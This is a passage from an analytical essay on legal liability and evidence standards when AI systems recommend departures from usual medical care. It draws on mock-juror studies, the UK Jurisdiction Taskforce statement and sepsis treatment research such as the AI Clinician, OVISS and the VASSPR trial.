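Tacconelli repeated the experiment with 1,188 Americans, 1,367 Germans and 198 physicians, who rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was. All three groups showed the same pattern, although the German public was harsher than the American public and the physicians were much more lenient. The physicians' views matter because German judges, who decide these cases without a jury, rely on medical experts. But only about 50 physicians read each scenario, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how they rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice.

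Later experiments looked at radiologists who disagreed with an AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) summarizes one in which mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or a cancer if an AI had correctly flagged it. They were less likely to side with the patient if they knew the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because ignoring an alarm looks less careless if half the AI's alarms are false.

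Another experiment varied only how the radiologist worked. According to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026), researchers led by Michael Bruno randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of a case in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the alert. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

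The effect on whole juries could be larger. If juries of 12 were drawn from people like these, about 95% of the juries would start out with a majority finding a breach after one reading, but only 47% would after two.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists already feel pressure to agree with AI, which can lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. If an agent proposed an unusual dose, the same pressure could lead a doctor to approve it against their own judgment. The table by Price, Gerke and Cohen gives that doctor a reason to refuse the dose, but the mock jurors' judgments give a reason to accept it.

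These experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size in court. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, follow a judge's instructions and deliberate before they vote. Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Participants also learn from the scenarios that the decision caused the harm, which real patients often struggle to prove. And because every scenario ended in harm, the experiments can't show how much of the blame came from the harm.

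### The UK's Legal Statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), concludes that existing English law can settle most disputes over who is liable when AI does harm that nobody intended. The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will find it persuasive. Some caution is reasonable because, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce's job includes promoting English law for new technology.

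An AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and a hospital can't be vicariously liable for it as it would be for a negligent employee. The hospital can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Hospitals also owe patients a "non-delegable" duty, which means they remain responsible for work they hand over to others. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that, under paragraph 36 of the statement, a National Health Service trust so bound can't escape liability by blaming a defect in a diagnostic tool on its developer. The trust may be liable even if it chose the tool carefully, although it can try to recover what it pays from the developer.

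The usual professional test still applies to doctors. Paragraph 62 calls for expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation. Careless use includes failing to check that a system suits the task, using it without understanding it well enough, and failing to oversee what it produces.

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Paragraph 67 gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is very good at finding tumors. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* adds that, in the taskforce's example, the hospital could have bought the system at a reasonable cost. Another example is an auditor who doesn't use AI to check for fraud in more transactions than people could review.

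Some lawyers were surprised by the idea that professionals could be liable for not using AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability: No regulation, no caselaw?* suggests that professionals should normally be free to choose among suitable tools, and that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. A doctor would probably not be liable for declining to use an agent that would only save ten minutes.

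Patients may struggle to recover money from a developer. Under paragraph 74, software that isn't part of a physical product may fall outside the UK's product liability law, which doesn't require proof of fault, in which case the patient would have to prove negligence. The developer couldn't necessarily escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the dose itself. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't relieve a negligent adult of responsibility. But the taskforce accepts that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

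### Whether doctors must follow a more accurate machine

Froomkin and colleagues (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at some kinds of diagnosis. Berz (2026) replies in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better average accuracy doesn't create a duty to use a machine or follow its advice.

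In a negligence case, a court decides whether a doctor's choice was reasonable given what the doctor could have known. It weighs the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it and the value of the activity. But a doctor can't tell from a machine's average score how likely it is to be wrong about a particular patient, who may differ from the people it was tested on. Nor can the doctor conclude that a machine that beats the average doctor would beat them.

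Suppose an agent picks the better dose for 90% of patients and doctors do so for 80%. The agent could be right for 92% of most patients but only 72% of the one in ten who have a kidney disorder. If doctors are right for 80% of both groups, patients with the disorder would do better with their doctors' choice than with the agent's.

Berz would recognize a doctor's duty to follow a machine's advice only if regilators have approved the machine, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who then rejected the advice would need a reason based on evidence.

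Accurate software doesn't always improve care. In the LungIMPACT trial, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays at five NHS trusts so that radiologists could read them sooner. UCLH (2026), the London hospital group that led the trial, reports that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis.

The best reply to Berz is that the same doubts apply to doctors. Few doctors have measured their own accuracy. A doctor who knows only the two averages gives a patient a better chance by following the agent. Doctors already rely on averages from drug trials, and they used general anesthetics for more than a century without understanding how the drugs worked.

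Berz answers that drugs have to meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while current certification of AI gives doctors no comparable assurance. That is a good answer for now, but it makes the quality of the evidence more important than the explanation. A doctor's understanding of a treatment does little for the patient if another treatment would have been better. If good randomized trials had tested an agent on patients like this one, its advice would be hard to reject without a specific reason, even if nobody could explain it.

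Strong evidence is already accumulating for some narrow tasks. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes an analysis of 115,973 old NHS mammograms. One human reader alone found 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.33 and fewer false alarms when AI was added. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second reader.

Berz's argument is most convincing when an agent departs from accepted practice, because its average accuracy mostly reflects ordinary cases.

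### Judging the decision instead of its outcome

In 1947 a spinal anesthetic paralyzed two men in an English hospital. Staff had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew about this danger at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles".

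People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found negligence. An instruction to guard against hindsight made almost no difference.

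Experts make the same mistake. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in cases where patients had been injured. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

A bad result is some evidence that a decision was wrong, but usually not much. Suppose the hospital had good reason to think there was a 90% chance that the higher dose worked 80% of the time, and a 10% chance that it worked only 60% of the time. One failure would lower the probability of the 80% success rate from 90% to 82%. Five failures in a row would lower it to 22%, and a hospital that kept giving the dose after that would need a strong justification.

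A hospital can limit hindsight in its own reviews by showing reviewers the file only up to the moment of the decision. It should also include files from patients who did well, so reviewers can't assume every case ended in harm. A court can't hide the injury, but it can give more weight to what people wrote before it happened.

The permission record and the agent's log help in judging a departure, and a missing log can count against whoever should have kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal judged the claimant's evidence of hearing damage generously and the employer's critically because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks courts may do the same if a developer should have recorded an AI's inputs, or a professional should have recorded a decision about whether its output was reliable,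 but did not.

This stops short of reversing the burden of proof, which the House of Lords refused to do in *Wilsher*. It also depends on a duty to keep the record. Berz notes that in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012) the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Patients in England usually have three years to sue, so a hospital should keep its logs for much longer than six months.

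Software also makes a new kind of evidence possible. If the hospital kept the patient's data and the exact version of the agent, experts can rerun the decision. They may find that the agent chooses the higher dose in 98 of 100 runs. If it does so in only three, that would suggest chance played a large part in the original decision. Experts can also change one kidney result to see whether the agent would have chosen differently.

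Suppose agents at two hospitals each gave a patient the higher dose, and both patients' kidneys failed. The departure at the first hospital was reasonable despite this outcome. The hospital can show that someone read the 40 charts beforehand and that independent specialists thought the dose reasonable for such patients. Its patient had healthy kidneys beforehand and accepted the dose knowing the risk, and staff ran the planned blood tests and stopped the drug when the results worsened.

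The second hospital has only the agent's calculation and an explanation that the agent wrote after the injury. The hospital's decision was careless, even if a later trial proves that the higher dose is better on average. The patient would still have to prove that the dose caused the kidney failure, but that should be fairly easy if the standard dose never causes it.

### When the departure becomes the accepted practice

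Suppose a trial shows that the higher dose is better and most doctors adopt it. If a doctor then gives the old dose and the patient does badly, that doctor has departed from accepted practice. The patient still has the formal burden of proof under *Hunter v Hanley*, but the doctor now has to explain why they gave the old dose.

The change usually happens in stages, and for a while both doses may be acceptable.

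| Stage | Doctor who gives the old dose | Doctor who gives the higher dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent or a few doctors propose the higher dose | Follows accepted practice | Needs to justify it |
| A good trial supports it and responsible experts adopt it | Follows accepted practice | Follows accepted practice |
| Guidelines recommend it and most doctors use it | Needs to explain the choice | Follows accepted practice |
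| Experts can no longer defend the old dose | Is probably negligent without a reason specific to the patient | Follows accepted practice |

Endorsement in a guideline is the clearest sign of the third stage. Berz argues that once a body such as NICE recommends a tool and doctors have enough information about it, a doctor who doesn't use it should have to explain why. A good reason might be that the patient refused or differs from the people the tool was designed for, but general unease about AI is not enough. As more doctors use the tool, professional custom can replace formal endorsement.

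In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, the economist Anton Korinek thinks AI is moving toward that point but has not reached it. He says getting there would take definitive evidence that AI is superior, professional guidelines, and validated standards. The date of treatment also matters, because a doctor who gave the old dose before the trial did nothing wrong by the standards of that time.

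Practice may change slowly even when a new tool is as good as the old one. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors from 21.5% of the country's clinics. The doctors judged hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection, then judged them again after receiving a test result. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI's prediction or a dipstick test, a familiar urine test, and gave the same accuracy for both.

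Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick test. If a dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate by 20 percentage points, the same result from the AI would move it by about 12. Roughly a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI. These doctors worked in clinics that used less technology, but Danish records showed that they treated patients and prescribed drugs much as other doctors did.

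Even doctors who used the AI sometimes misread it. The usual dipstick test detects 81% of infections and is negative for 58% of people without one. If half of patients are infected, a positive result raises the probability of infection from 50% to 66%, while a negative one lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. They also counted a dipstick result again when the AI's result already reflected it.

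The survey measured doctors' first reactions to a hypothetical tool, and they might come to trust a real one with experience. But it suggests that custom could lag well behind the evidence. Under *Bolam*, the third of doctors who ignored the AI could still testify that working without it is proper. The patient would then have to show that this view had no logical basis.

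## Applying the legal, medical and computational tests to sepsis treatment

Programs that learn from hospital records have already recommended departures from ordinary care, most prominently in sepsis. When sepsis becomes septic shock, the blood vessels widen so much that blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels. Between 30 and 40% of patients with septic shock still die (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*).

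Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give sepsis patients, and when. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) noted that no sepsis treatment was universally agreed on, and trained a program on past cases to look for a better one. A better-known program followed in 2018.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program on records of about 17,000 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 from other US hospitals. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours the program could choose any of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

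The reward was 100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. If we ignore the small discount for later rewards, an average return of 60 would mean that 80% of patients survived. Komorowski and colleagues first calculated the average return of the treatments doctors had given, then searched for the policy with the highest return.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its choices had reliably higher value than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

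Both results depend on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the AI Clinician would have, and there may have been very few of them. The program makes 18 choices for each patient over three days. If doctors chose its preferred treatment 80% of the time at each step, about 1,400 of the 79,000 test patients would have matched it throughout, but probably none would have if doctors chose it half the time. An importance-sampling estimate could therefore depend on only a few patients.

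*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter and colleagues, 2019) examined what the program would have ordered for individual patients and questioned whether the records supported the claim. Jeter and colleagues also complained that the complexity of medical machine learning had let researchers publish with relatively little oversight. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019) advised researchers to check how many patients an estimate effectively rests on, and whether the program had all the information that influenced the doctors. Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team helped write them. The team also published a longer account of its methods, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

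The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence, because a useless rule could produce it. Suppose a rule recommended no vasopressors for anyone. The patients whose treatment matched the rule would mostly be those who never needed the drugs, and they would die less often than the other patients.

Despite these doubts, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, cites an estimate that models like the AI Clinician could cut the death rate from around 13% to around 5%.

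No trial has shown anything close to that. ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in emergency departments, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors, roughly the direction in which the AI Clinician moved. Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal saw no benefit in the earlier vasopressors. Fewer patients in the earlier-vasopressor group had fluid in the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%). Slightly more died or needed dialysis, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician's individual doses, which might work better than one strategy for everybody.

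### When to start vasopressin

A later project studied the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor. Doctors usually begin with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low. International guidelines from 2021 did not set a norepinephrine dose at which to add it, but noted that some doctors do so at 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the unit for all the norepinephrine doses below.

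In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on data from another 628 patients there and 10,217 at 227 other US hospitals. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

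| At the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who would get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

The model recommends a modest change in when patients receive the drug but a large change in how many receive it. It would have treated at least 5,698 patients who never received the drug.

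When doctors' actions matched the model's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in these hospitals died. If the whole reduction were real and applied to all of them, about 36% would have died, or five fewer per hundred.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how easily confounding could explain this. They calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to account for the entire result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

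E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome corresponds to an RR of about 1/√0.81 = 1.11, so E is 1.46. By the same formula, a factor with links of only 1.27 could make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the site of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with its source, for example by draining an abscess. A team that does this promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, so links of 1.27 seem quite possible.

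The result also depended on the researchers' modeling choices. It was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave each part of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. A doctor would not expect the best time to start a drug to depend on such settings.

### A prospective trial

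Researchers at Intermountain Health, a hospital group in Utah and Idaho, had already begun VASSPR, a randomized trial of early and late vasopressin described by Peltan and colleagues. Each of 13 hospitals alternated monthly between the two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. Nurses started vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 under the early strategy and 0.4 under the late one. Doctors could override the threshold for any patient.

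The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, and *JAMA* published the results in October 2026. Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no significant difference in 28-day survival and similar results for hospital stay and other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, was slightly more common when treatment started early. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier treatment improved neither mortality nor other outcomes.

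Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. With almost twice as many patients, the chance would have been over 90% on the same assumptions. Starting everyone earlier is therefore unlikely to reduce deaths by five percentage points, though a small benefit or harm remains possible.

VASSPR did not test the OVISS model, which also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. If the best moment usually falls between 0.1 and 0.4, one strategy could be too early and the other too late, and both could have the same results. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that in OVISS, outcomes worsened when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the model advised.

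Kalimouttou and colleagues' own data also gave reason to doubt that treating everyone earlier helps. As a check, they examined a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock, and found no link with lower mortality. The trial is strong evidence against the simple reading of OVISS, that treatment should start earlier, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a model can pick the right hour for each patient. Only observational records support that second claim.

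### Would responsible doctors support the recommendation?

Many doctors start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or lower. At the 227 hospitals, a quarter of the patients whom doctors put on vasopressin started it at 0.17 or lower, and the median at the California hospitals was 0.14. Peltan and colleagues chose 0.1 and 0.4 because both lay within ordinary US practice. There are also good biological reasons to start early. Septic shock leaves patients short of the body's own vasopressin, and high doses of norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm.

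The doctor would therefore satisfy both *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. VASSPR doesn't change this, because a court has no obvious reason to condemn either an early or a late start if the two lead to similar results.

For some patients, though, the model starts earlier than most doctors do. A quarter of its starts came at 0.08 or lower, below even the early threshold in VASSPR. A doctor who started that early would need experts willing to defend the decision for that patient. A reason based on the patient's condition would help those experts more than a published odds ratio.

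### Are the experts divided?

Before VASSPR, published sources disagreed about when to start vasopressin in septic shock. ICU Management & Practice (2025) described a study in which patients who started vasopressin within six hours had 31% lower odds of death. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argued that survival depended on how sick patients were when they got the drug, not on the exact timing. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* called the best timing uncertain but leaned toward starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses.

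Experts also disagreed about how much OVISS showed. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advised caution because the apparent benefit was larger than earlier trials would lead a doctor to expect. In those trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

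Freedman's test therefore allowed a trial of early against late vasopressin, and the Cleveland Clinic planned one. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a pilot with about 300 patients, whose first aim is to test whether prompts in the electronic record can make doctors start at different doses.

Researchers now have less reason to repeat VASSPR's comparison in the same kind of patients, but they still don't know whether the model's timing is better than a simple threshold. A trial that randomly assigned patients to one or the other would need about 1,500 patients per group to detect a fall in deaths from 41% to 36%. If the true effect were closer to the 5% relative reduction in the earlier trials, which would lower deaths to about 39%, the trial would need about 9,400 per group. HospiMedica reports that the OVISS researchers plan to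 use the model in clinical settings before expanding nationally. Equipoise would justify randomizing patients in that first stage, but it would not justify national use before the results are known.

### Do the records hold enough comparable cases?

Few of the 14,453 patients in OVISS started vasopressin when the model recommended it. Among 2,362 patients who received the drug and for whom the model also recommended it, doctors started it in the hour the model recommended for only 338 (14%). An hour in which neither the model nor the doctor started vasopressin also counted as agreement, so a high rate of agreement would not mean that doctors had tried the new policy on many patients.

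Suppose researchers described patients only by the four features that mattered most to the model (time since shock began, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate) and divided each into five bands, giving 625 states. Only 908 of the 3,608 patients in the model's training data received vasopressin, an average of about 1.5 starts per state. Starts would cluster in some states, and a few might pass a threshold of 10, but in most of the others a method like SPIBB would copy the doctors. On this rough count, there are far too few starts for the method's proven guarantees to apply.

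OVISS used a different safeguard. The researchers estimated the model's return by importance sampling, and it exceeded the doctors' by 31 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. The lower limit is above zero, which is encouraging. But the interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that the whole difference came from prompter care of the infection.

| Test | Starting vasopressin at about 0.20 | Letting the model decide for every patient |
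| --- | --- | --- |
| Support from a responsible body of doctors | Yes | Doubtful for the earliest starts |
| Division among experts | Yes before VASSPR, much less reason for a trial now | Yes, so a trial is justified if experts accept each choice |
| Enough comparable records | Perhaps in the commonest situations | No |

All three tests give the least support to the earliest treatment starts. Few doctors begin treatment that early, so defenders of the practice are harder to find and there are few records of it.

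The tests conflict on starting vasopressin at about 0.20. The law already allows a doctor to do it. Equipoise would have allowed a researcher to assign it at random before VASSPR, and SPIBB may not allow it to become more common than it already is. If doctors started vasopressin for a quarter of the patients in some poorly recorded state, SPIBB would start it for a random quarter. Random choice would be an acceptable reason for treating patients differently in an approved trial, but a doctor could hardly give it in court to explain why one patient got vasopressin and the next did not.

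### The three approaches compared

In the table, the column for medicine combines the rules for trials with those for innovative practice.

| | Negligence law | Medical ethics and trials | Safe policy improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the default? | Care that responsible or competent peers accept | Treatments that informed experts support | The policy that produced the records |
| Who bears the burden? | The patient who sues | Whoever wants to adopt the new treatment | Whoever wants to replace the baseline |
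| How strong must the proof be? | More likely than not | In trials, usually a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. For a single innovative treatment, no fixed figure | Probability 1 − δ of losing no more than ζ |
| What if evidence is missing? | The patient usually loses | Experts may disagree, which can justify a trial | The program copies the baseline |
| Whom does it protect? | The individual who was harmed | Each participant against treatment no informed expert would choose, and future patients on average | The average patient |
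| What role does consent have? | Patients must hear about reasonable alternatives and important risks | Participants normally agree, but a review board can waive this | None |
| How does the default change? | Professional opinion shifts, or a court rejects a practice | Trials change expert opinion and guidelines | Developers collect new records and retrain |

The burdens conflict less than they appear to in the table, because a court rules on a decision after harm has occurred, while a hospital sets its policy in advance. A hospital could reasonably win a lawsuit over starting treatment early and still refuse to make early treatment its policy.

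### Where a guarantee can mislead

Safe policy improvement takes the baseline as given, so the value of its guarantee depends on the quality of the baseline care. Doctors at the Pittsburgh hospitals in OVISS started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California. A model that improves on Pittsburgh's practice may not improve on California's. In the California test group, the estimated gain was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, though that group was also small.

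A court can ask whether the baseline itself was acceptable. Suppose a hospital routinely waited hours to treat dangerously low blood pressure because it was short of nurses. A program that did no worse would meet its mathematical guarantee, but the hospital could still be negligent, like the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The average outcome can also improve while one group does worse, as with the strong and frail patients in the dosing case. Suppose early vasopressin prevents 36 deaths among 900 patients but causes 20 among another 100 who have weak hearts. If doctors could have identified the patients with weak hearts beforehand, the families of the 20 who died would have a strong complaint.

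These figures are invented, but the slightly higher rate of cardiogenic shock in VASSPR makes the worry reasonable. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), a small study of one hospital with a written threshold of 0.25, points the same way. Among patients whose doctors broke the rule, 9 of the 19 who started vasopressin early developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 5 of the 38 whose doctors waited too long to give it. With so few patients and no random assignment, these results are little more than a reason to check.

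Kalimouttou and colleagues compared results by age, sex and race and found no significant differences. Peltan and colleagues planned to compare patients with and without chronic heart disease, which is more useful here. Their software withheld its reminder about vasopressin when a patient's record showed a condition that might change the balance of risk and benefit. A developer could add such limits to a learned policy, but only if someone knows which groups to protect.

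### Consent without time to ask

None of the mathematics accounts for what patients want. The OVISS researchers didn't need consent to use old records, because the California data no longer identified anyone and a review board waived consent for the Pittsburgh data. Being allowed to learn from those records does not establish permission to treat future patients differently.

Medicine also makes exceptions to individual consent. VASSPR enrolled patients without it because doctors often have to start vasopressors within minutes. The review board accepted that the risk was minimal because both strategies were part of usual care, doctors could override them, and the researchers used only routine data. The hospitals gave intensive-care patients information about the study.

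A trial of the OVISS model might qualify for the same waiver if the model only advised doctors and kept within the usual range of doses. The case for a waiver would be much weaker if an agent started the infusion itself, or started it at norepinephrine doses at which hardly any doctor would.

### Words and numbers

The legal and medical tests have the opposite weakness, in that they leave some thresholds undefined. *Bolam* does not specify how many doctors make a responsible body, and the 2021 guidelines advise doctors to add vasopressin when the response to norepinephrine is "inadequate". A doctor can judge what counts as inadequate, but an agent needs a numerical threshold or a person to ask.

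De Nadal's hospital supplied the number by turning the guideline into a threshold of 0.25, and VASSPR built its thresholds into the orders that nurses carry out. Experts can also put numbers on their own judgment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored the decisions of critical care physicians who received AI advice on sepsis cases, using a grid in which experts had rated the quality of each treatment. Such a grid could show an agent which choices the experts consider nearly as good as the best one, and which they would reject.

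Doctors don't always follow a numerical threshold, however. At de Nadal's hospital, they followed it for only 63% of 155 patients. Some may have had excellent reasons for departing from it, but the hospital would need to record those reasons to tell sensible exceptions from lapses.

The precision of a numerical guarantee can also obscure a judgment that would be plain in words. In sepsis, a guarantee with δ at 5% would apply to a score that combines survival with lactate and blood pressure, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. When Kalimouttou and colleagues changed those weights, their mortality result was no longer significant. If developers presented the weights as a choice about patients instead of a technical setting, a review board could debate them as it debates the main outcome of a trial.

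VASSPR may also provide better records for the next model. Its hospitals changed thresholds on a fixed schedule, so a patient's assigned strategy depended on the month rather than on a doctor's impression of how sick the patient was. Peltan and colleagues say other researchers may request the de-identified data. They could use it to check whether patients did better when their assigned threshold fell close to the moment the OVISS model would have chosen.
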